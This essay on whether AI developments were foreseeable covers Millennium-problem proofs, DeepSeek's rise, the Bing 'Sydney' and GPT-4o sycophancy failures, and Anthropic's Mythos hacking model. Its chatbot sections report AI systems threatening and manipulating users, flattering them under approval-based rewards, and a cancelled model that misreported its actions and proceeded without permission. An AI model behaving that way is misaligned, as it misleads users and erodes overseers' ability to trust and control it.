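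### Was there a gap between hard problems and new ideas?

Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027, which he now calls "woefully off". He hadn't expected FrontierMath scores to rise so fast. He also thought there might be a larger gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and having new insights.

I think most people who doubted AI in 2025 had some version of this second reason, and it was a good one.

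Benchmark problems are known to have solutions that an expert can find within days, but mathematicians have tried and failed for decades to solve famous open problems.

The gap was narrower than it looked, partly because some open problems needed existing ideas applied in new places. After OpenAI released 372 papers in October (Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026), mathematicians posted their reactions in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite tricks, a construction from ergodic theory that he had used in work on curvature, in the solutions to two problems that he thought could hardly be further apart.

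Navier–Stokes had also become easier before AI solved it. Quanta's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the method to two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who layered infinitely many well-behaved flows into one flow that breaks down. By 2023 they had done this for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, but the outside force they needed was not smooth, and the remaining task was to make it smooth. Mayland's base rate, one solution among seven problems that were about a century old on average, left out this progress. A specialist in fluid equations could have told him that there was a promising new approach to one of the problems.

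Forecasters also had little reason to expect such a large effort from OpenAI. Mayland thought Millennium problems needed deep thought over very long periods. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents over 88 hours, which amounts to as much as 880,000 hours, or a century of continuous work. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars.

### What people could have inferred by the end of 2025

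By December 2025, it was reasonable to expect that AI would soon solve open mathematical problems, though it was much less clear whether it would solve a famous one. AI had won Olympiad gold with a general method and could answer two-fifths of the FrontierMath problems, and companies had an automatic way to train it further. The first Erdős proofs followed within weeks.

The timing was partly foreseeable, and a median forecast of 2054 was no longer defensible. Multiplying Hassabis's estimate of a year and a half by Todd's factor of one to three gives a range from mid-2026 to mid-2029. A forecaster who allowed for a good chance that Hassabis was wrong might still have given 20% to a correct solution by the end of 2027, leaving aside the prize rules.

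Nobody outside could have picked the month, and OpenAI's own staff had only days of notice. They began training the model on 28 August and tried it on the Millennium problems after hearing a rumour on 1 September that someone had solved two of them. The rumour concerned Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had in fact solved a version of the Euler problem. Their progress had been slow for most of a year, and their first computer-checked proof dated from late August. (Buckmaster's statement appears to suggest that OpenAI benefited from their work. OpenAI denies having seen it, but can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models.)

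The number of results was the hardest part to foresee, because nothing in the 2025 scores suggested that one company would release hundreds in a day. Even in October 2026, a month after Navier–Stokes, the mathematician Tim Santens wrote that he had thought one of them, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, was "complete science fiction". The full proof came six weeks later. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that someone at dinner the evening before it appeared asked him whether a proof was still several years away. He answered that nobody should be sure of such things any more. He had better evidence than anyone had a year earlier, including an AI proof that the zeros lie at most 3/8 from the line where Riemann conjectured they were.

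## Was DeepSeek's rise visible before January 2025?

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched o1, which OpenAI had announced the previous September. Anyone could download R1 for free. The surprise was that a Chinese company had reproduced o1's abilities so quickly and, it seemed, for so little money.

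### What happened in January

On 26 January the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", as Fortune (2025) reported, and DeepSeek's app topped the App Store charts. The next day investors sold shares in companies that depended on heavy AI spending. Shares in Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use, fell 16.86%. *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025) described the $589 billion loss as the largest any company had ever suffered in a day. California Insider's *Nvidia Loses Nearly $600 Billion in Biggest Single-Day Market Loss in History* gives $593.7 billion, probably because it used a slightly different closing price and number of shares.

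The US government also seemed surprised, according to Meyer's *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* (2025). President Trump called DeepSeek's rise a "wake-up call" for American industry. Energy Daily reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman called R1 "an impressive model" and promised to bring forward some releases. Meta reportedly set up four "war rooms" of engineers to work out how DeepSeek had done it, according to Fortune's *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech* (2025).

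Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI later said the company had told senior US officials that it was four to six months ahead of its competitors (The Washington Times, 2025). That estimate was about right, since DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI announced o1. An official who believed OpenAI and thought its closest competitor might be Chinese would have expected something like R1 in early 2025.

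### Eight months of public evidence

DeepSeek released its V2 model in early May 2024 and charged 2 yuan, or about 28 US cents, for a million tokens of output. The next day, Patel and Nishball (2024) worked out in *OpenAI Is Doomed?* whether DeepSeek could make money at that price. DeepSeek said that a server with eight Nvidia chips could produce 50,000 tokens a second, which is 180 million an hour. At 28 cents per million, the server would earn about $50 an hour and cost about $15 an hour to run. The server would never be fully busy, but the margin was wide enough that DeepSeek did not need to subsidise the price. Patel and Nishball also estimated that training V2 took a twentieth of the computing power used to train GPT-4. They concluded that Chinese companies were "now competitive as well".

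V2 started a price war in China. Alibaba cut the price of one of its models by 97% on 21 May, as KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China* reported in English, and Fortune (2024) covered the discounts a day later. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had already written in his newsletter that "Made in China will be a thing for AI models", as it was for electric cars and drones (Clark, 2024, *Import AI 372*). He added that papers like DeepSeek's showed how many talented teams China had, despite US restrictions on its access to chips.

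On 20 November DeepSeek (2024) announced R1-Lite-Preview, an early version of R1, and said that open models were "coming soon". R1-Lite-Preview scored 52.5% on AIME, a hard mathematics contest for American school students, against 44.6% for OpenAI's o1-preview, according to *Reasoning Revealed*. It did worse than o1-preview on graduate-level science questions and some coding tasks. People could test the model themselves instead of relying on these scores, because DeepSeek gave everyone 50 free messages a day. One early user, commenting on the forum post *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, found it as good as o1-preview at school competition problems but worse than the original GPT-4 at understanding a short story.

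By the end of the year, English speakers could also read a long interview with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, which a Chinese outlet had published in July. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translated it and called the company "the Chinese AI lab to watch". ArnoldIT's *Chinese AI Lab Deepseek Grinds Ahead…Allegedly* (2024) discussed the translation on 31 December. Asked why V2 had surprised so many people in Silicon Valley, Liang said that it was quite ordinary by American standards, and that people were surprised because a Chinese company had joined in as an innovator.

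Finally, in late December, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) described the model on which DeepSeek built R1. It gave the training cost that would alarm investors a month later, and it made R1's name public by saying that V3 had learned some of its reasoning from "DeepSeek-R1". The cost also drew attention outside the report. The blogger thezvi, in *DeepSeek v3*, called V3 "The Six Million Dollar Model" and complained that the television channel CNBC had made too much of the cost.

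### What the $5.6 million covered

DeepSeek calculated the cost of training V3 by multiplying the hours its chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour. The chips were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made to comply with US export rules.

| Stage of training | GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
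| Final training to improve its answers | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The main stage of V3's training took 2,048 chips about 54 days, or about 2.7 million GPU hours. That total is plausible, since *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to predict the time needed to train a model of V3's size on the same amount of text and got about 2.5 million GPU hours.

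The V3 report said directly below its cost calculation that the total excluded earlier research and experiments. The total also left out salaries, data centres, the purchase of the chips, and the extra training that turned V3 into R1. Meyer's article nevertheless gave $6 million as the cost of R1, though it mentioned the excluded research.

In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) likened the $6 million figure to quoting the price of one part as the price of the whole product. They estimated that DeepSeek had spent about $1.6 billion on servers, including well over $500 million on GPUs. Outsiders can't be sure of these amounts, partly because DeepSeek shared its chips with High-Flyer, but even $500 million is about 90 times the headline figure.

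Much of the alarm came from comparing the cost of one training run with that of entire investment programmes. In the week of R1's release, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. A fair comparison is with another training run. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. V3 was several times cheaper than that, not thousands of times.

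### Was V3 ahead of the trend?

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B did no better than V3, despite taking 30.84 million GPU hours to train on better chips. That is 11 times as many hours as V3 took. V3's mixture-of-experts design could account for nearly all of this difference. The model consists of many smaller networks and uses only a few of them for each token, so it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time. Llama uses all 405 billion for every token, also 11 times as many, and the amount of computation needed for training depends mainly on the number in use. Other companies had built mixture-of-experts models before, and DeepSeek had shown with V2 that it could make them work well.

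Amodei argued that V3 was roughly on the existing trend. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling about fourfold a year. He also thought V3 was somewhat worse than the best US models of a year earlier, which he counted as another factor of two in cost. By these estimates, it would be normal for V3 to cost about an eighth as much to train as those models.

His factor of eight is a bit high, because he also wrote that V3 came close to US models only seven to ten months older. If costs fall fourfold a year, training becomes 4^(7/12) = 2.2 to 4^(10/12) = 3.2 times cheaper over that period. With the factor of two for quality, V3 should be 4.5 to 6.3 times cheaper. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was 5.4 times cheaper, which is still about on trend.

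This result depends heavily on the yearly rate. In 2020 Amodei's team at OpenAI estimated that better algorithms alone cut costs by a factor of 1.68 a year. At that rate, V3 should have been only about three times cheaper, and DeepSeek would have been well ahead. Amodei also runs a competitor and had argued for stricter export controls a few weeks earlier, so he had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement. However, Patel and colleagues also cite a factor of four a year, and the older estimate left out gains from better hardware and from using it more efficiently.

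DeepSeek did make real advances. V2 introduced a way to compress the data a model stores about the text it has processed so far. Gradient Flow reported in 2024 that this cut the memory needed for that data by 93.3% compared with DeepSeek's previous model, which made V2 much cheaper to run. Some of V3's ability may also have come from other companies' work. The House Select Committee on the CCP later judged it highly likely that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of US models without permission.

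V3 was therefore very good engineering, but observers could have expected some company to achieve most of its cost savings by the end of 2024. Amodei thought the new thing was that a Chinese company had achieved them first, which is close to what Liang had said about V2 in July.

### Why so few people noticed

Many Americans assumed export controls would keep China well behind. The US had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The week V2 came out, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said the US was "two or three years probably" ahead (CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on US-China AI competition*). A shortage of chips was one of his main reasons.

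Schmidt changed his mind before the crash. In November he said that limiting China's hardware had "worked for a while", The Harvard Crimson (2024) reported. In another interview, CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*, he admitted he had been wrong and had never thought Chinese models could rival the best American ones. He named Alibaba's Qwen as an example, so DeepSeek wasn't the only evidence.

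The export controls had been too weak for too long to justify his earlier confidence. High-Flyer bought 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips in 2021, before any restrictions existed. Until October 2023, Nvidia could sell China H800s, which had the same computing power as the banned H100s but slower connections between chips. Sheehan and Winter-Levy note in *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money* (2025) that DeepSeek bought most of its chips while this was still legal. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told Meyer that the controls had so far reduced China's capacity to train AI by only 10–15%.

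The controls may still have been useful. Liang said in July that bans on advanced chips were a problem for DeepSeek, but money never had been. Sheehan and Winter-Levy concluded that DeepSeek had disproved only the most optimistic theory, that controls could stop China from training any leading model. Controls could still slow China down, because serving AI to billions of people takes far more chips than training one model.

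Few people in the US were reading Chinese companies' papers. The person who posted about R1-Lite-Preview on the day it appeared followed AI closely, but wasn't really familiar with DeepSeek and had thought Chinese companies were at least a year behind. The poster also wrote that Chinese companies tended to exaggerate their models' abilities by gaming benchmarks, but doubted that DeepSeek did. The risk of gaming was a fair reason to be sceptical of the scores in November, but a much weaker one once people had tried the model. The policy researcher Tim Fist later told Congress that DeepSeek had caught Washington off guard although its "research was publicly available" and its reliance on US chips was known. He compared Washington's reaction to the surprise over a Huawei smartphone in 2023.

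Investors were mostly watching the few US companies they thought were rich enough to compete, but this doesn't fully explain why they panicked when they did. In December, Google had released a cheap reasoning model that Patel and colleagues thought was about as good as R1, and it got almost no attention. But R1 was Chinese, free to download and available in a popular app. Amodei suspected that people also liked being able to read its reasoning, which o1 kept hidden.

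### The analysts who weren't surprised

Patel and colleagues wrote on 31 January that DeepSeek was "not exactly 'new' news" to people who followed the field closely. Their claim is credible because Patel and Nishball had written about DeepSeek the day after V2's release. Clark's newsletter is similar evidence. Amodei's statement that Anthropic noticed V3 in December is weaker evidence because he made it after the crash.

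The writers deserve credit for paying attention to DeepSeek, but none of these articles gave a probability that it would match OpenAI by a certain date or predicted a sell-off. Both Amodei and Patel's team argued that investors had drawn the wrong conclusion, because when training becomes cheaper, companies spend the savings on better models and keep buying chips. Amodei called the fall in Nvidia's share price "baffling". Knowing a lot about DeepSeek might even have made the sell-off harder to predict, because an expert would not have expected investors to treat month-old information as news.

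### How much of the shock was foreseeable

By May 2024, it was clear that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, could build strong and unusually cheap models. From 20 November, anyone could see that it would soon release an open reasoning model close to OpenAI's. A careful reader could therefore have predicted the kind of event accurately, and its timing to within a few months.

DeepSeek's V3 report also made the size of its technical advance public in late December. The size of the market's reaction was not foreseeable, because it depended on many investors discovering the same cost figure at once and misunderstanding it. US officials had less excuse than investors for being unprepared, because competition with China was their responsibility and they could have learned most of what they needed from DeepSeek's papers.

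*DeepSeek Is Running Three AI Races at Once* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that markets barely reacted when DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026. A US government analysis found that V4 was probably the most capable Chinese model so far, but about eight months behind the best American ones.

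## What was known before the Bing and GPT-4o chatbot failures?

AI companies have also misjudged how their own products would behave. In February 2023 Microsoft's new Bing chatbot insulted users, argued with them and told one that it loved him. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it four days later because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In both cases, someone had noticed a problem before the release.

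### How Bing's chatbot behaved

Microsoft was racing Google when it opened the new Bing to a limited group of users in early February 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that within days the chatbot was insisting the year was 2022 and telling people who corrected it to change their attitude. The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose talked to it for two hours and wrote in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* that it declared its love for him and tried to persuade him to leave his wife. It also told him its name was Sydney, Microsoft's code name for the chatbot. Other testers reported that it threatened them when they tried to get around its rules.

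Microsoft blamed long conversations, which it said could confuse the model, and limited chats to five exchanges per session and 50 per day. Only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, according to Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*. In the first week, 71% of users had given the AI answers a thumbs-up (Search Engine Roundtable, *Microsoft*, 2023). An average rating like this is nearly useless for finding rare failures, even serious ones, because if every one of those very long conversations had gone badly, overall approval would have fallen by only about one percentage point.

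Microsoft had already tested Sydney outside the lab when Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". He had a point, though. TechSpot's *Microsoft on what it learned in the first seven days* quotes the company's admission that it "didn't fully envision" some uses of the chatbot, such as social entertainment.

### Complaints from India and advice from OpenAI

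Microsoft began testing a chatbot called Sydney in India in late 2020, using earlier models. On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, a user in India named Deepa Gupta complained about it on Microsoft's public support forum. According to the complaint, Sydney became rude after Gupta compared it with a robot called Sophia. When Gupta threatened to report it, it replied that nobody would listen and that "You are irrelevant and doomed". Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, noted that this was the same behaviour that had just made news in the United States. Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but found that they resembled those Roose and others had received.

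Another forum user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. A support agent replied that she wasn't sure she understood and asked whether this was "regarding a Bing issue" (Matsakis, 2023, *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*). Mikhail Parakhin, Microsoft's head of advertising and web services, said in February that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". In the fuller statement on Marcus's blog, he called the problem "a genuine surprise" and said his team had been focusing on accuracy, responsible-AI issues and security. He later acknowledged that the team had missed some cases.

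OpenAI, which supplied the model, reportedly warned Microsoft too. According to a *Wall Street Journal* article from later in 2023, summarised in TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)*, OpenAI had advised Microsoft early that year to slow down because the model needed more training and reducing inaccurate or bizarre answers would take time. The account came from unnamed people after the warning had proved right, so hindsight may have made the warning sound more specific than it was.

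| Evidence before the launch | Date | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that posted racist messages on Twitter within a day | 2016 | Everyone |
| Other feedback from the Sydney tests | From late 2020 | Microsoft |
| Complaints on Microsoft's forum | From 23 November 2022 | Everyone |
| OpenAI's advice to go slowly | Early 2023 | OpenAI and Microsoft |

The forum complaints were public, but they would not have helped an outsider much. Someone who found them in January 2023 would have learned that a test chatbot in India was rude, but not that Microsoft was about to add a newer version to its search engine. Ben Schmidt, an executive at the data company Nomic, drew attention to the thread on 20 February, after Roose's article.

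Microsoft knew what Sydney was for. A couple of angry posts on a large support forum are weak evidence, but a tester could have checked these in a few minutes by repeating Gupta's conversation.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's second post-mortem of the GPT-4o update, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives the timeline. OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, staff could see from early use and feedback that the model wasn't behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

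Users shared screenshots of the flattery, and *The User Is Always… a Genius!* called the results "laughable and sometimes worrisome". OpenAI said the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's first post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

Researchers call it sycophancy when a chatbot tells users what they want to hear, even if it is false or bad for them. Reinforcement learning can cause this if the rewards favour answers that please people. OpenAI scores each answer on several reward signals, weights the scores and adds them up. The April update added a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

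A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the total rewards are

honest: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.6w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w

The honest answer gets the higher reward as long as w is below 0.4. Suppose w starts at 0.30 and OpenAI tests two changes separately, each of which raises it to 0.37. Both look harmless, but together they raise w to 0.44, and training begins to favour flattery. Something similar may have happened in April, because OpenAI reported that each change had looked beneficial by itself.

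### What researchers had already published

Perez and colleagues at Anthropic described sycophancy in 2022 in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. In their tests, simulated users introduced themselves and their views, then asked the model multiple-choice questions about politics, philosophy or language research. Larger models, up to 52 billion parameters, repeated the user's view more often. Training on human preferences, the method that had turned GPT-3 into the more helpful InstructGPT, did not reduce this and sometimes increased it.

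*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) found that sycophancy also increased with size in Google's PaLM models, by 19.8% from 8 billion to 62 billion parameters and by another 10% from 62 billion to 540 billion. Models trained to follow instructions even agreed that 1 + 1 = 956446 if the user claimed to believe it, although most rejected such sums when the user gave no opinion. But ChatGPT and Google's Bard showed no significant sycophancy in preliminary tests, so a reader in August 2023 could reasonably have thought that companies had mostly fixed the problem in their products.

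That view became much harder to hold two months later, when *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reported sycophancy in all five assistants tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

| What the user did | How the assistants responded |
|---|---|
| Asked for comments on an argument, poem or solution, and said they liked or disliked it | More praise if the user liked it, more criticism if not |
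| Replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" | Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions |
| Tentatively suggested a wrong answer | Accuracy fell by up to 27% (Llama 2); GPT-4 was the most robust |
| Asked about a famous poem but named the wrong poet | The assistants often repeated the error, though they could identify the real poet |

Sharma and colleagues also looked for the cause in 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. Agreeing with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, although no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6%. They then tested Claude 2's preference model, a program that learns to predict such choices and whose scores serve as the reward in training. It scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a brief correction 95% of the time. Corrections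 that included an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. These figures are close to the worst case, because the researchers used the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts for each sycophantic answer.

Optimising for human preferences increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others. Two kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. When the researchers instead used the preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two kinds decreased. The research supported a warning that rewarding approval can increase sycophancy, but not a prediction that it always will.

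Later research suggests that the source of the ratings matters. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) studied three collections of human preferences and found that raters only slightly favored agreement overall, often in cases where the user was right. The exception most relevant to ChatGPT is Chatbot Arena, a site where members of the public vote on answers from different models. When a user there made an invalid moral or personal claim, voters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 23.4 percentage points. The gap was 3.4 points among the paid raters in Anthropic's data. OpenAI couldn't have known these figures in April 2025, but ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings also came from ordinary users, so they may have rewarded flattery more strongly than the research on paid raters suggested.

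### Why OpenAI released it anyway

Before releasing the new version of GPT-4o, OpenAI ran it on fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with other users'. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly name sycophancy as the problem.

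OpenAI's launch process did not measure sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time and the company's published guidelines for its models discouraged it. The tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. The company released the update because users liked it, and later said this "was the wrong call".

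The A/B test was badly suited to detecting flattery. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings and then judged it partly by counting them, so a model that had learned to flatter would do well in both training and the test. The testers' unease was more independent evidence, so it deserved more weight. Still, experts may often feel slightly uneasy about a new model, and OpenAI hasn't published how often its testers felt that way about updates that turned out fine, so we can't tell how strong the warning was. Even so, it justified a few more days of testing, since the update was routine and hundreds of millions of people would receive it.

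At Microsoft, the forum complaints don't seem to have reached anyone responsible for Sydney. The support agent didn't recognise the product, and the executive in charge believed there had been no complaints. OpenAI's testers did reach the decision-makers, but they trusted the numbers more. If the *Journal*'s account is right, Microsoft also heard OpenAI's warning and decided that launching quickly was worth the risk, so unclear responsibility can't explain why it went ahead against that advice.

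### Did the lesson hold?

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let bad behaviour block a release even when the A/B tests looked good. GPT-5, released that August, was less sycophantic. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian article from October 2026, cites OpenAI's figures showing that sycophantic answers fell from 14.5% for GPT-4o to under 6% for GPT-5 in targeted tests. Early measurements of real use, also from OpenAI, showed a fall of 69% among free users and 75% among subscribers.

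At least once, OpenAI also kept its promise about blocking releases. In September 2026 it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), the model wasn't always honest about what it had done and sometimes went ahead without asking permission. The GPT-4o episode may not have been the only reason for the cancellation, because AI agents had caused much more serious incidents by then.

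Sycophancy hasn't gone away. Willison quotes a 2026 Anthropic study that found it in 9% of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality, so a company that tracked only the overall rate would miss where the problem is worst.

OpenAI said in 2025 that memory features, which let a chatbot remember things about a user, sometimes increased sycophancy, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since found one. Across 14 models, putting a profile of the user directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

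### Kind, timing and size

Microsoft could have foreseen the kind of failure Bing suffered, because users had reported almost exactly the same behaviour about twelve weeks earlier. Outsiders who remembered Tay could have expected some embarrassment, but probably not declarations of love. Microsoft could also have predicted the timing fairly well, since people were bound to provoke the chatbot as soon as they could use it. But it could not have predicted the scale of the failure from a few complaints, which did not show how often Sydney turned hostile or suggest that one columnist's conversation would reach the front page of the *New York Times*.

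Anyone who had read Sharma and colleagues could have predicted that giving more weight to users' approval might make ChatGPT more sycophantic. But outsiders could not have predicted when this would happen, because OpenAI did not announce the update in advance and disclosed the new reward signal only after withdrawing the update. OpenAI's staff knew the release date and how many people would be affected, but they had less reason to expect such a large change from one update, because the published studies had found a persistent tendency in many models rather than a sudden increase in one.

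## Was the jump in AI hacking ability in 2026 foreshadowed?

In April 2026 Anthropic held back a model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of what its tests had shown. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, announced that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

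Hacking of this kind requires finding a vulnerability (a security flaw in a program) and then developing an exploit (a working way to use it). Anthropic said Mythos Preview was far better than earlier models at both. It gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic wanted them to find and fix flaws before attackers got similar models, and offered up to $100 million of free use.

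On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell warned the heads of several of the largest US banks about the model. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that they called the meeting at short notice, while many of the executives were in Washington for an industry event. The chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs attended. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reported that Canada's finance ministry and central bank met Canadian bank executives that Friday.

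### Which officials knew beforehand

Senior US officials had private warnings. On 29 March Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that Anthropic was telling top officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026. Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance and Bessent questioned the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's parent company, Microsoft and two security companies about AI and cyberattacks a week before Mythos was released. So Bessent already knew something about the problem when he met the bankers.

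*How Anthropic’s Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, 2026) describes an April call in which Vance was alarmed about attacks on small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, partly because of a White House briefing. This may have been a second call, since the reported participants and dates differ, so it doesn't show how worried Vance was before the announcement.

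The briefings did not leave the government ready. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told The Hill (2026) that it "was not prepared to deal with this". He said some officials had predicted in the summer of 2025 that AI was reaching a plateau, and that people in the administration were now realising it had not. Ball is only one witness, and he had left the White House by then, but the government's later decisions support his account. According to Lawfare, an executive order in early June set up a voluntary process for companies to share models with the government before release. Less than two weeks later the administration banned access to Mythos worldwide, then lifted the ban at the end of June.

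The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is in charge of protecting civilian infrastructure, was badly placed to respond. Anthropic said it had briefed CISA, but two weeks after the announcement the National Security Agency could use the model and CISA still couldn't, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). CISA had also lost more than a third of its staff, and the president had proposed cutting its budget by up to $707 million.

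Officials outside the US had less warning. Finance ministers and central bankers had expected to spend the International Monetary Fund's April meetings on war in the Middle East, private credit and government debt, but they mostly talked about Mythos, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026). Some European regulators complained that they lacked information about the model, because most of them had not been able to test it. Insurance Journal's *ECB to Quiz Bankers About Risks of Anthropic’s New AI Model* (2026) reported that supervisors at the European Central Bank were still gathering basic information in mid-April.

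Some authorities said they were ready. François-Louis Michaud, the new head of the European Banking Authority, said the agency had been hiring security specialists and was "not starting from scratch". Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) reported that on 22 April a group convened by the Bank of England said the UK financial industry was prepared. This was the industry's judgement of itself after a meeting, which is weaker evidence than a test.

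### What anyone could have read

An outsider could have followed the rise in AI hacking ability for more than a year. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a paper from the think tank IAPS, traces the number of flaws that AI found. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) covers the warnings of February and March 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published its first overview of trends in December 2025. The table lists the main evidence in order of publication.

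| Evidence | Public from |
|---|---|
| First previously unknown software flaw found by an AI model, at Google | 2024 |
| Chinese state-backed hackers used Claude in attacks on about 30 organisations | Late 2025 |
| Best score on Cybench, a hacking test, up from 35% to 82% in a year | End of 2025 |
| AISI's estimate that the length of cyber tasks AI can do doubles every eight months | 18 December 2025 |
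| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 flaws in open-source software | February 2026 |
| OpenAI rated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, "high" for cyber ability for the first time | February 2026 |
| Leaked draft of Anthropic's Mythos announcement | 26 March 2026 |
| **Anthropic announced Mythos Preview** | **7 April 2026** |
| AISI's faster estimate, a doubling every 4.7 months (internal in February) | 13 May 2026 |
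| Epoch AI's estimate that Mythos was seven months ahead of trend | 11 June 2026 |

The number of flaws developers reported finding with AI rose very quickly, from single or double digits through most of 2025 to 500 with Opus 4.6 and, two months later, thousands with Mythos. These counts are a poor measure of ability, because a company that spends ten times as much on searching will find more flaws with the same model. But they did show that AI could find flaws in real software as well as in tests. Goldstein recalls in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio pointed out at the end of 2025 that AI had begun finding large numbers of unknown flaws.

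The attacks by Chinese hackers showed that criminals or states could use such models, which had been a separate doubt. Axios reported that the AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work by itself.

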